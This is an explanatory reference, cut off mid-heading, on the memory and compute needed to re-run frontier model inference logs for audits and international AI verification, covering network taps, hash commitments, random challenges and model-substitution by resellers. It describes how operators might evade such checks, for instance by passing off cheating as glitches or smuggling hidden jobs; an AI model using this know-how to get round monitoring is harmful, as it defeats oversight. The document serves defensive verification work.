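# Recomputing frontier AI inference for audits: the compute it takes and what limits it

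## What does it mean to recompute a logged AI answer, and who would want to?

Recomputation is a way to check a record of what an AI system did. The company that runs a model logs a session's input text and output text, along with the model and settings used. Someone else later runs the same model on the same input and compares the result with the log. A match is good evidence that the log is true, while a mismatch means the log is false, a different model gave the answer, or something technical went wrong in one of the two runs.

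The *operator* runs the hardware and makes claims about it, and the *auditor* checks those claims. (Much of the literature uses the cryptographers' terms, "prover" and "verifier".) Anyone with a good graphics card could try re-running a small model at home. Frontier models, the most capable of their day, need racks of specialised chips, and a single session can be as long as several novels.

### How a model produces an answer

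A language model works on *tokens*, pieces of text about the size of a short word. Training sets the model's *weights*, also called parameters, which are the billions or trillions of numbers that store what it has learned. In a *forward pass*, chips process tokens through the model's layers in order, multiplying by each layer's weights, to compute a probability for every possible next token. Software then picks one, usually with some randomness, so a usable log must include both the text and the settings used for that choice, such as the seed that starts the random-number generator.

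During *prefill*, the model processes the input. The chips have all the input tokens from the start, so they work on many at once, and the speed of their arithmetic limits how fast prefill runs. During *decode*, the model writes the answer. Each new token depends on the one before it, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 1,000 forward passes. The chips have to fetch weights from memory again on every pass, so they spend much of decode waiting for memory.

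The computation for each token also uses all the tokens before it, through a mechanism called attention. The chips store intermediate values in a *KV cache* (for "keys" and "values") so that they don't have to recompute them at every step, and this cache grows with each token of the session. Providers can also reuse a cache when a new request begins with the same text as an old one. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for checkable token bills, therefore splits each input into a prefix whose cache the provider reuses and a remainder that goes through prefill. An auditor who starts with no cache has to compute both.

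Reading trillions of weights from memory to serve one request would be wasteful, so operators process a *batch* of requests together, and each read yields a token for every request in the batch. An auditor who re-runs a logged request alone, without the rest of its original batch, loses this efficiency because each read then yields only one token.

Many of the largest models are *mixtures of experts*. Their layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model series built for million-token contexts, describes a design that also includes shared experts, which process every token. The weights used for any one token are the model's *active parameters*. An auditor needs memory for all the parameters but computes each token with only the active ones.

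Unlike the operator, the auditor starts with the answer already generated. The auditor can therefore run a *one-pass check*, feeding the logged input and output through prefill together and testing whether the model would have produced each output token. Where that isn't enough, the auditor has to do a much slower *token-by-token replay*, repeating decode step by step as the operator first ran it.

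### Who would ask for a re-run

A customer who pays an AI service for a named model can't easily tell whether that model wrote the text they get back. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists what a provider might run instead: a smaller model of the same family (say, 8 billion parameters instead of 70 billion), a copy with less precise weights that costs less to run, a fine-tuned variant, or a model from a different family. According to *API-TAIL* (2026), sending even a fraction of requests to a cheaper model cuts costs, and no single response reveals the substitution. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), which deals with gateways that pass requests on to several vendors, names misconfiguration as another possible cause besides fraud.

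Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, traced 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, through the code of 187 academic papers. They tested 24 endpoints at three of these resellers, and eleven failed a fingerprinting test, which identifies a model by its characteristic responses. On MedQA, a medical benchmark, the accuracy of Gemini-2.5-flash fell from 83.82% through Google's own service to about 37% through the resellers. These results provide only limited evidence about official providers, and Zhang and colleagues add that a fingerprint match can support a charge of substitution but doesn't prove it.

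All these tests use the returned text, since that is all the customer gets. A full re-run is a stronger test, but it requires the model's weights. Customers could re-run an open-weight model themselves, but for a closed model they need someone to whom the provider grants access.

An independent auditor might want to recompute a logged AI answer. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want outside experts to verify AI companies' safety and security claims with deep access to non-public information, and they define four levels of assurance for such audits. At the lowest level, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. At the second, they see samples of logs and records of how the company allocates its computing power, and they reproduce some of its internal evaluations, which is recomputation on a small scale. The third level requires detailed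 logs with cryptographic proof of origin. An audit at the top level, called "treaty-grade", should catch deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden inference jobs. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that the two upper levels could cost several million dollars a year per company, and neither was feasible when they wrote.

Demand for some kind of auditor already exists. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that six American companies signed a voluntary White House accord on AI on 29 September 2026. The signatories have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, though Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Illinois law now requires an audit, but Bramwell (2026) complains in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers.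 Who Will Do It?* that the profession to carry it out does not exist.

The problem is hardest between rival states. Suppose the United States and China agreed to deploy only models that had passed certain tests. Each would want to check that the other's data centres really ran those models, rather than take its word for it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists hard-to-falsify audit trails as one route to verification. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, finds that verifying rules on AI in data centres looks possible within a few years of serious effort. One approach it describes uses special monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides have verified.

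Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give the best map of where a re-run fits. They break verification into four tasks:

- confirm that declared models and their outputs came about as claimed;
- confirm that the declared models, data and code have the properties the rules require;
- account for all use of the known data centres;
- rule out hidden data centres.

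Re-running logs does the first job directly. It also helps with the next two, because an auditor who knows what actually ran can check whether it followed the rules and add up the computing time it took. It doesn't help with a data centre that nobody has found.

Baker and colleagues also describe six largely independent layers of evidence: security features inside the chips, network taps, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Recomputation is used with the taps and sensors, which record what the hardware did so that a separate trusted cluster can check the declared work against the record. Some versions could be retrofitted to existing chips, an advantage because new chips take years to design. But Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until research on them advances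 considerably.

### One request, from capture to verdict

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, has published a detailed plan for such an audit. The working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), assumes the worst case, in which two hostile states distrust each other's chips and software. It is a draft open to correction, and much of the system has not been built, but its sequence of steps is still the clearest way to see what a re-run is for.

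When a customer asks a chatbot a question, the question enters a group of servers over a network link, and the model's answer leaves over the same link. A *network tap*, a device on that link, copies the passing traffic. The tap receives the question and answer in one stream of bytes, mixed with file transfers, administrators' sessions and other customers' traffic. It computes a *hash* for each group of packets, without singling out the question. A hash is a short fingerprint of fixed length that changes completely if one bit of the data changes, but does not reveal the data.

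The auditor receives only the hashes. The operator keeps the data and writes a manifest listing which hashes belong to which file or answer. From then on, the operator is committed to the exact content of the exchange, even though the auditor has not seen it. Cryptographers call such a hash a *commitment*.

Days or months later, the auditor challenges the operator by picking stored hashes at random and demanding the data behind them. *If you can't trust, then verify*, a plain-language retelling of the scheme, describes this happening thousands of times a day. These checks cover only a tiny share of the traffic, but Cankaya thinks that is enough because he assumes a covert adversary. Such an operator would like to break the rules but cannot risk being caught, and a single bad sample would expose it.

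The operator now delivers the data to an *audit environment*, a sealed facility from which only an agreed verdict can leave. It also delivers the manifest entries and the technical details of the original run, such as the chip type and batch size. Inside, each party has a computer that it trusts. These computers separately reassemble the packets into a question and an answer, check them against the hashes, and have the model run again.

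The recomputed answer must then be compared with the logged one, which is tricky because chips round their results and the errors depend on the order of the arithmetic. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, obtained bit-exact matches by recording the right details of the original run. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* outlines a looser test, which measures how well a permitted computation predicts the output's tokens. The better the prediction, the less room the operator has to smuggle out the results of some other job.

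If the re-run confirms the log, software checks whether the model was on the approved list and whether the customer used it for something forbidden. The parties' computers must agree on the verdict before anything leaves the facility. If there are no violations, the verdict may contain only the relevant hashes.

The sequence can end early in three ways. An operator who cannot produce data that fit the hash has failed the challenge. A re-run that doesn't reproduce the output is more ambiguous: the technical details may have been false, the equipment may have malfunctioned, or the job may not have been what the operator claimed. If the parties' computers give different results, no verdict is released and the discrepancy has to be investigated. Cankaya doesn't specify what an investigation would involve. He knows this is a serious gap, because the agreement would collapse if every glitch were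 treated as cheating, but an operator could pass off cheating as a glitch if glitches were excused.

### Why the operator cannot rewrite the log

An operator with something to hide might want to hand over a more innocent log. Once the auditor holds the original log's hash, the substitute would need to have the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find such a text for a modern hash function.

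But a hash can show only that a log hasn't changed since it was hashed, not that the log was accurate. If the operator alone computed the hashes, it could invent a log, hash it, and months later show the auditor that the two match. The tap guards against this by hashing the bytes that actually crossed the wire, before anyone knows which of them the auditor will ask about.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, specify a device that hashes the traffic between the data centre's machines and the outside world. It sits just behind the point where the encryption of outside traffic ends, so that it can hash readable text. Guards and inspections have to ensure that no cable bypasses it. The operator will fear that the auditor's device leaks customer data along with the hashes. A passive splitter, a piece of optical fibre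 that divides a beam of light in two and contains no electronics, therefore gives the operator a copy of every bit that goes to the auditor. The operator computes the same hashes from its own records and can check that nothing else is being sent.

The operator has to store a lot of data for this, because a hash is useless once the data behind it are gone. Chat services commonly send each output token in its own wrapper, which adds about 200 bytes by the estimate of Cankaya and colleagues. An answer of 100,000 tokens then carries about 20 megabytes of packaging and less than one megabyte of text. Operators don't usually keep packet headers, which hold each packet's addressing information. If a tap hashed the raw stream, nobody could reproduce the hashes later, as Cankaya explains in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*. Either the tap has to separate headers from content,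 or the operator has to start storing both.

Cankaya estimates that taps on the data centre's links to the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of its upfront cost. Tapping the far heavier traffic between the chips inside would cost perhaps 0.2% to 1.5%. The German stock exchange already monitors its network with similar devices, but the arrangement of mutual checks around the tap is untested.

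The re-run is the step of an audit that needs its own frontier-scale hardware. The total compute depends on how many re-runs the auditor needs and how much memory, arithmetic and time each one takes, for a model with trillions of parameters and a log of a million tokens. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random challenges would have a 96% chance of exposing a data centre that misreports one record in a thousand, however much traffic it handles. In the MIRI paper, Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept a verification system only if it costs less than 10% of what the monitored hardware does, and ideally less than 1%. Whether a few thousand re-runs fit within that limit depends on how much each one costs.

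## How much memory does it take to hold the model and a long context?

Before an auditor can re-run anything, the model has to fit into the machine. Graphics chips (GPUs) read their data from fast memory mounted beside the processor, and even the newest chips have less than 300 GB of it each. Two things take up most of that space during a re-run: the weights and the KV cache. Their sizes follow from two formulas:

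weight memory = parameters × bytes per parameter

KV cache = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per value × tokens

The bytes depend on numerical precision. A 16-bit number takes two bytes, an 8-bit number one, and a 4-bit number half a byte.

Companies rarely publish the dimensions of their largest models, so the calculations in this and later sections use a hypothetical *example model*. It has 10 trillion parameters, of which 500 billion are active for each token, and stores its weights and cache at 8 bits per value. Its weights therefore take 10 TB, all of which must be loaded into memory.

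The cache formula needs more explanation. In every layer, each token leaves behind a *key*, which later tokens compare themselves with, and a *value*, which they read in proportion to how well the key matches. That accounts for the 2. Attention runs in parallel *heads*, each with its own short vectors. The example model has 120 layers and an attention width of 16,384, which makes 128 heads of dimension 128, but groups of 16 heads share one key and one value. Each layer therefore stores only eight pairs per token:

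2 × 120 × 8 × 128 × 1 byte = 245,760 bytes per token

The *example log* is one million tokens long, with 900,000 tokens of input and 100,000 of output. Its cache takes about 0.25 TB, a fortieth of the size of the weights. If the attention heads did not share keys and values, the cache would be sixteen times as large, nearly 4 TB. Prefill also needs working memory, but processing a long log in chunks can keep this to a small fraction of the total.

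### Three machines and four models

The smallest machine worth considering is a server with eight GPUs. NVIDIA lists one such server, the DGX B300, at 2.1 TB of GPU memory and 62 TB/s of memory bandwidth. The *example rack* in this reference is the GB300 NVL72, which links 72 GPUs closely enough to run one model together. NVIDIA lists it at 20 TB and up to 576 TB/s. Its nominal capacity is 288 GB per GPU, or 20.7 TB in all. But *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, a profile by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the usable memory at 278 GB per GPU, so 20 TB is the safer number to plan with.

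The rack's successor, the Vera Rubin NVL72, has 20.7 TB of memory and 1,400 TB/s of memory bandwidth, according to NVIDIA. It reads its memory more than twice as fast, but it can't hold a noticeably larger model.

The table covers three open-weight models from 2026 and the example model. Its last three columns give the share of each machine's memory that the weights and the cache for a single log of a million tokens would fill.

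| Model | Parameters | Weights | Cache, 1M tokens | 8-GPU server (2.1 TB) | GB300 rack (20 TB) | Vera Rubin rack (20.7 TB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.75 trillion | 0.75 TB | 0.9 GB | 36% | 4% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | about 0.85 TB | about 5 GB | 41% | 4% | 4% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.6 TB | 12–25 GB | 77% | 8% | 8% |
| Example model | 10 trillion | 10 TB | 246 GB | 488% | 51% | 49% |

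The weight formula somewhat underestimates the size of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. At half a byte each, its 2.8 trillion parameters should take 1.4 TB, but the weights in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* repository come as 96 files of about 17 GB each, or 1.6 TB in total. The configuration details in SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* explain the difference. The 4-bit format needs a scaling factor for every group of 32 weights, and Moonshot kept the attention layers and shared experts at higher precision.

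Similarly, the layer dimensions in *DeepSeek-V4* imply that about 97% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's weights are in the routed experts, which use 4 bits. The table assumes 8 bits for the rest. According to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the newer V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters in its main network and another 196 billion in a lookup memory, though each token uses very little of that memory. DeepSeek labels the published weights as 8-bit, and the table counts every parameter at 8 bits.

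All three models fit in one server. An auditor with one log needs one copy of the weights and one cache. A copy of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card on Dell's portal lists a server with B300 GPUs as a compatible platform. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators for Kimi K3, but that advice suits an operator serving many users at once.

An auditor also has to keep old models. According to a summary of the release on PyTorchKR (2026), a Korean developers' forum, DeepSeek announced that it would retire V4-Pro and, from 14 September 2026, send all requests for it to V4.1-Flash. The model named in a request may therefore not be the one that answered it. The log has to record which weights ran, and somebody has to store those weights for as long as the log can be challenged.

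### How current models shrink the cache

The example model uses full attention, an older design in which every layer keeps a separate cache entry for every token. On the example rack, the 10 TB left after loading the weights would hold about 40 sessions of a million tokens each. Operators want to serve far more users than that at once, and model designers have cut the cache drastically.

In DeepSeek-V4, some layers merge the cache entries of every four tokens into one, while others merge those of every 128. Each merged vector serves as both key and value, which removes the factor of 2 from the formula, and most of its numbers are stored in 8 bits. A sliding window keeps the last 128 tokens uncompressed to preserve the detail of the most recent text. According to the technical report, the resulting cache is about 2% the size of that of a 16-bit model with eight key-value heads of dimension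 128. With V4-Pro's 61 layers, the 16-bit cache would take 250 GB at a million tokens, so V4-Pro's takes about 5 GB.

The four-token layers also use *sparse attention*. A small component called an indexer scores the stored entries, and each new token reads only the 1,024 with the highest scores. This reduces arithmetic and memory traffic but not storage, because the chips must keep every entry in case a later token reads it. They must also store extra keys for the indexer.

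V4.1-Flash shrinks the cache further by sharing it between layers. Some layers compute new entries, others reuse an earlier layer's entries but make their own selection of which to read, and a third group reuses both the entries and the selection. The shared entries are stored at 4 bits per number. According to the report, this part of the cache takes 890 bytes per token, 1/437 of what DeepSeek's first model needed. For a million tokens, that is less than 1 GB, compared with about 390 GB for the first model. The sliding windows add a small amount that does not grow with the log.

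Kimi K3 instead uses *linear attention* in 69 of its 93 layers, replacing the growing list of entries with a running summary of fixed size. Judging by the published dimensions, these summaries take a few hundred megabytes in total, however long the session is. Each of the other 24 layers stores one compressed vector of 512 numbers per token. For a million tokens, those 24 layers together need 12 GB at 8 bits per number or 25 GB at 16.

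If the example model compressed its cache as well as DeepSeek-V4 does, the example log would need about 10 GB instead of 246 GB. An operator could then keep roughly a thousand such sessions in the rack instead of 40. The auditor would gain much less, because the 10 TB of weights would still have to fit in memory. Compression matters more if the auditor has to rebuild the whole original batch, which needs a cache for every request.

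One of these savings makes an audit harder. When operators store reusable caches on disk, they may leave out the sliding-window entries to save space. DeepSeek-V4 can rebuild the missing entries exactly by processing the last 128 tokens for each layer, or about 7,800 tokens in total for V4-Pro. V4.1-Flash processes only the tokens in the most recent window, so its rebuilt entries are approximate. DeepSeek found a negligible loss of quality, but an auditor who starts from an empty cache will compute slightly different numbers from the operator's. To match them exactly, the auditor would need a log of where the operator resumed from a stored cache.

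### How large are the closed models?

Outsiders can only estimate the parameter counts of most leading American models, using indirect evidence, some of it poor. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 is one exception. Lockwood, who keeps technical notes on AI systems, lists it at 1 trillion parameters, with 35 billion active.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates a model's size from its factual recall. Earlier experiments suggest that a model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of knowledge per parameter, so a larger model should recall more obscure facts. A researcher can test open models of known size, fit a line through their scores, and use it to estimate a closed model's size from its score. This gave about 9.7 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But *subquadratic fraud*, a blog post, reports a corrected version of the calculation that gives 1.5 trillion for GPT-5.5, 1 trillion for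 Anthropic's Opus and 4.6 trillion for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, all with large error bars. Recall also depends on how often the training data repeated a fact, so two models of equal size can get different scores.

Parameter counts for newer models come mostly from leaks. 新智元's *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布*, a Chinese news report, reports a rumour that GPT-6 Astra has about 10 trillion parameters. 钛媒体's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里* repeats the rumour and adds an estimate of 8 trillion for Mythos 5. Neither figure deserves much weight. The second article also attributes Mythos, an Anthropic model, to OpenAI, and its figure of 3.5 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 differs from the 2.4 trillion that 快科技's *DeepSeek下一波大模型被指即将问世* (2026) gives for Qwen 3.8 Max.

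Estimates of training compute don't reveal a model's total parameter count either. Our World in Data, using a database kept by the research group Epoch AI, gives GPT-6 Astra the highest estimate of any notable model, about 940 septillion calculations. That total depends on the number of active parameters and the amount of training data, so it doesn't show how many more parameters are in the experts that a given token skips.

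Even careful estimates of model size are imprecise. Thompson, who maintains a long-running table of model sizes, says that an entry of 2 trillion parameters means somewhere between 1 and 3 trillion, or up to 4 trillion if the error is a factor of two. Newer models are also not always larger. Epoch AI's *frontier language models have become much smaller* estimates that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have around 200 and 400 billion parameters respectively, about a tenth the size of the older GPT-4.

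The evidence suggests that the closed frontier models have perhaps 1 to 10 trillion parameters. The example model is at the top of that range, so it is a more demanding case than a typical model. Its size is still plausible. NVIDIA uses a 10-trillion-parameter mixture of experts in its training projections, and 快科技's *DeepSeek V4.1 Pro或为2万亿参数* (2026) relays a report that DeepSeek is training a model of 2 trillion parameters and plans one of 8 trillion.

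### One server or one rack

With room set aside for one long log, an 8-GPU server can hold about 2 trillion parameters at 8 bits, or about 3.6 trillion at Kimi K3's mix of precisions. That covers every open model in the table. The example model would need five such servers but only half of the example rack, which could hold about 19 trillion parameters at 8 bits. Uncertainty about the size of closed models therefore has a limited effect on the hardware needed. At 8 bits, GPT-5.5 would fit on one server if it has 1.5 trillion parameters, and in one rack if it has 9.7 trillion.

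With 16-bit weights, only V4.1-Flash would still fit in the server, at 1.5 TB. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would grow to 3.2 TB and Kimi K3 to 5.6 TB, and both would need several servers or part of a rack. The example model would need 20 TB for its weights, which is all the usable memory of a GB300 rack, and another 0.5 TB for a 16-bit cache. A Vera Rubin rack could hold both, but the remaining 0.2 TB would be too little working space for the software, so the auditor should plan on two racks.

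The auditor has to re-run the model with the weights in the form the operator served, because rounding them changes the model's outputs, and serving a less precise copy is one of the substitutions an audit is meant to catch. Current practice reduces the memory needed, since the three open models all ship mostly at 4 or 8 bits. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 with 4-bit weights from the fine-tuning stage onward, so its 4-bit version is the standard model rather than a cut-down copy.

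If a model doesn't fit in the GPUs' memory, the example rack has another 17 TB attached to its CPUs. That memory runs at 14 TB/s, about a fortieth of the speed of the GPU memory. An auditor could keep part of the model there, or stream the weights through a much smaller machine, but either would make the recomputation slower.

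## How long does it take to check a log in one pass?

The example rack takes about 34 seconds to check the example log in one pass once the model is loaded. The operator's chips took far longer to generate the log's 100,000 output tokens.

### Why known tokens can go through together

Suppose a logged answer begins "Paris is the capital". The operator's chips had to generate "Paris is" before they could predict the next word, but the auditor can read both words in the log. The auditor runs the question and the whole answer through prefill, which computes the predictions for every position in one pass, including those after the question, after "Paris" and after "Paris is". Attention uses only earlier tokens, so the prediction after "Paris" doesn't use "is", even though both words are in the input. If the log is accurate, the predictions match those of the original run, apart from rounding.

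The auditor then applies the logged sampling settings and random seed to each prediction and compares the resulting token with the one in the log. The model makes each prediction from the logged text, so a mismatch at one token doesn't affect later comparisons.

Several published schemes check a log in one pass. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) feeds the prompt and the output through a trusted copy of the model as one sequence. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses a single prefill to recompute the model's internal values for all tokens and compares them with a compact record supplied by the operator. *VeriLLM* (2025), a scheme for networks of machines run by parties that don't trust each other, also relies on prefill for its checks.

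Karvonen and colleagues note that prefill often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as decode. The gap is much wider when a single request has the hardware to itself. In *Context Parallelism for Scalable Million-Token Inference* (2024), Yang, Yang and colleagues ran Meta's Llama 3 405B on a server with eight H100 GPUs. Processing 128,000 input tokens took 42 seconds, or about a third of a millisecond per token. Generating each output token after that took 46 milliseconds.

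Operators already use one-pass checking to speed up their own services. In *speculative decoding*, a fast method drafts several tokens and the full model checks them all in one pass. *VeriCache* (2026), for example, drafts with a compressed KV cache and checks the draft with the full cache. An auditor runs the same kind of check on a much longer text, the operator's entire answer.

### Counting the operations

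The work has two main parts. For a log of T tokens, and counting each multiplication or addition as one operation:

weights: 2 × active parameters × T

attention: 2 × layers × attention width × T²

In the first formula, each token takes two operations per active parameter, because the chips multiply by the parameter once and add the result to a running sum.

The second formula is based on pairs of tokens, because in each layer the chips compare every token with all the tokens before it. Each comparison takes one multiplication and one addition for each number in the attention width. Mixing in the earlier token's value takes the same amount again, so each pair takes 4 × width operations. A log of T tokens has about T²/2 pairs, so each layer takes about 2 × width × T² operations. Sharing keys and values between heads makes the example model's cache sixteen times smaller, but it doesn't reduce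 the arithmetic because all 128 heads still make their own comparisons.

For the example log, the two parts come to:

2 × 500 billion × 1 million = 1.0 × 10¹⁸ operations

2 × 120 × 16,384 × (1 million)² = 3.9 × 10¹⁸ operations

The example rack's 72 GPUs have a combined peak of about 360 petaFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, or 3.6 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. No program keeps all the arithmetic units busy all the time. At an assumed 40% of peak, the total of 4.9 × 10¹⁸ operations takes 34 seconds.

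| Length of log | Weights (operations) | Attention (operations) | Attention's share | Time on the example rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ | 0.04 × 10¹⁶ | 4% | 0.07 s |
| 100,000 tokens | 1.0 × 10¹⁷ | 0.4 × 10¹⁷ | 28% | 1.0 s |
| 254,000 tokens | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 50% | 3.5 s |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | 3.9 × 10¹⁸ | 80% | 34 s |

Attention takes more compute than the weights when T exceeds the number of active parameters divided by (layers × width), which is about 254,000 tokens for the example model. Doubling the length of a log roughly doubles the work when the log is far shorter than this, but nearly quadruples it when the log is far longer. An auditor who budgets a fixed time per token will therefore be far off on long logs, because the million-token log takes about 35 times as long as the 100,000-token one, rather than 10 times.

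Very short logs are also inefficient, because the rack needs 17 milliseconds to read 10 TB of weights from its memory, which is how long the arithmetic takes for about 2,500 tokens. Below that length, the chips mostly wait for memory, so it makes sense to check many short logs together.

### Do real systems reach 40% of peak?

Yang and colleagues provide the closest published comparison. They ran a million tokens through Llama 3 405B on 128 H100 GPUs in 77 seconds, at 63% of the chips' peak. Llama has the same attention width as the example model, has 126 layers instead of 120, and uses all of its 405 billion parameters for each token. The pass takes 4.9 × 10¹⁸ operations, coincidentally the same as for the example model. At 63% of its own peak, the example rack would need 22 seconds.

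However, the comparison is somewhat generous because Yang and colleagues measured against the H100's 16-bit peak, and the newer chips' 8-bit peak is harder to reach. Llama is also a dense model, so the GPUs didn't have to send tokens back and forth between experts.

Mixture-of-experts models have reached a lower share of peak throughput in measurements. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025), a post from the group behind the SGLang serving software, reports 18,471 input tokens per second per GPU for DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models. With 37 billion active parameters, the arithmetic for the weights alone comes to about 1.4 petaFLOP/s, or 27% of the 8-bit peak of a GB200, the predecessor of the GPU in the example rack. The rate rose to 26,156 tokens per second with 4-bit experts and 8-bit attention, but some of the arithmetic then ran in a format with a higher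 peak.

Those tests used inputs of only 2,000 tokens, where attention is a small share of the work. In the example log, attention is 80% of the work, and it can use the chips more efficiently. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB300 NVL72* (2026) reports that the attention routine took 205 milliseconds on 128,000 tokens. If one GPU handled all the heads of a layer, as the test's configuration suggests, the routine ran at about two-thirds of the GPU's peak 8-bit throughput.

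At those two rates, the example log takes an estimated 27 seconds, a little less than the assumed 34. The weights take 10 seconds at 27% of peak, and attention takes 17 seconds at 65%.

A whole system loses more time than its individual routines do. In the same GB300 tests, a complete prefill of 128,000 tokens took 8.6 seconds on eight GPUs, some of which were used for decode. Based on R1's published dimensions, the GPUs ran at about 15% of peak if all eight shared the prefill, or 29% if only four did. Before LMSYS split the input into chunks of varying size, the same prefill took 15.2 seconds because GPUs holding later layers sat idle until the earlier layers finished.

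At 15% of peak, the example log would take about 90 seconds. Unlike an operator, though, an auditor has no user waiting for the first word of a reply, so it can queue several logs to keep the GPUs busy. That makes 40% of peak a reasonable assumption for a steady stream of long logs on well-tuned software. A single log on a new setup might take two or three times as long.

### What newer attention designs save

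The example model uses full attention, the kind that takes the most compute. Sparse attention, described in the previous section, avoids most of the comparisons. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that, at a context of a million tokens, V4-Pro uses 27% of the operations per token that its predecessor V3.2 used, although V4-Pro has more active parameters. The smaller V4-Flash uses 10%. V3.2 already used sparse attention, so the reduction relative to full attention is larger.

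If the example model copied V4-Pro's design, half its layers would use the four-token sparse attention and the other half would use the 128-token kind, which reads every merged entry. By a rough calculation, the main attention would then fall from 3.9 × 10¹⁸ operations to about 0.02 × 10¹⁸.

The indexer would then take more compute than the attention itself, because it still has to score every merged entry for every token. Its compute therefore grows with the square of the log's length. If it were half as wide as the main attention, it would add about 0.12 × 10¹⁸ operations. The whole check would take 8 seconds instead of 34, and the weights would account for nearly nine-tenths of the compute. DeepSeek has since adopted a hierarchical indexer in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, presumably to reduce the scoring further.

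On short logs, the indexer can add more work than it saves. In *DeepSeek-V3.2 on GB300*, a benchmark report from the widely used open-source serving project vLLM, inputs were again 2,000 tokens long. V3.2 processed 7,360 input tokens per second per GPU, compared with 22,476 for R1, which has no indexer. The indexer's extra work was the main reason for the difference, though immature software also contributed. During decode, V3.2's design began to give a net benefit somewhere between 10,000 and 20,000 tokens.

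Models with linear attention, such as Kimi K3, can still check a log in one pass, even though their running summary at each position depends on the one before it. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, Moonshot unrolls the updates over a chunk of tokens, which turns them into matrix multiplications that GPUs can do in parallel. The GPUs still process the chunks in order, but the total work grows only in proportion to the log's length.

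If the example model kept full attention in only about a quarter of its layers, as Kimi K3 does, its attention would need about 1.0 × 10¹⁸ operations, and the check would take about 14 seconds. Very long logs would still take disproportionately more compute to check because of the full-attention layers.

### Fewer GPUs and more time

An auditor without a rack can use fewer GPUs and wait longer. Eight of the rack's GPUs, again at 40% of peak, would finish the example log in 308 seconds, just over five minutes. In vLLM's tests, each GPU in a GB300 rack had 14% higher prefill throughput than one in a stand-alone B300 server. At that lower throughput, an eight-GPU B300 server would take nearly six minutes.

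Such a server has room for only about a fifth of the example model's weights, so it has to load the rest during the check. The auditor can send all one million tokens through the first layer, then all of them through the second, and so on. That way, the server has to load each layer's weights only once, and it can copy in the next layer's weights while the GPUs work on the current layer.

An average layer of the example model has 83 GB of weights and keeps the eight GPUs busy for about 2.6 seconds, so the server has to load about 32 GB of weights per second to avoid leaving the GPUs idle. A few fast solid-state drives reading in parallel can supply that, and the links from the server's main memory to its GPUs can carry much more.

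Memory doesn't limit this method. Two layers' weights take about 167 GB, and one set of intermediate results for a million tokens takes 33 GB at 16 bits. The GPUs don't have to store the full 246 GB cache, because the auditor won't generate anything afterwards and can discard each layer's keys and values, about 2 GB, before moving on to the next layer.

Serving software already streams weights this way. vLLM (2026) describes a version built by engineers at Meta and NVIDIA, which copies the next layer's weights from CPU memory while the GPU computes the current layer. For DeepSeek-R1, they kept half of the expert weights in CPU memory, and the copying still added no time because it all happened during computation. They found that prefill gained little from batches of more than about 64,000 tokens, so they could halve the number of GPUs per model copy and reduce the communication between them.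 Their test hardware had an unusually fast link between CPU and GPU, but the example log allows more time for copying because a million tokens give the GPUs far more work per layer.

This method suits short logs only if the auditor groups them. The eight GPUs can do the arithmetic for a 10,000-token log in 0.65 seconds, but the server must still load 10 TB of weights, which takes 100 seconds at 100 GB per second. Checking about 150 such logs together would keep the GPUs busy for the full loading time. An auditor usually has a sample of logs to check, so grouping them only adds some delay.

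In principle, a single GPU could check the example log in about 41 minutes. Older hardware is slower. Yang and colleagues took about 20 minutes to run a million tokens through Llama 3 405B on a server with eight H100s. In their test on 128 GPUs, each GPU computed attention only 7% slower than a single GPU working alone, so a second rack should come close to halving the 34 seconds.

*VeriLLM* splits the model into segments of consecutive layers, gives each verifier the values that entered its segment, and lets the verifiers run at the same time. Using more segments shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total number of operations. The scheme needs a record of the values at every boundary between segments, which an ordinary log of text and settings doesn't contain.

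### Why a session is cheaper to check than a request

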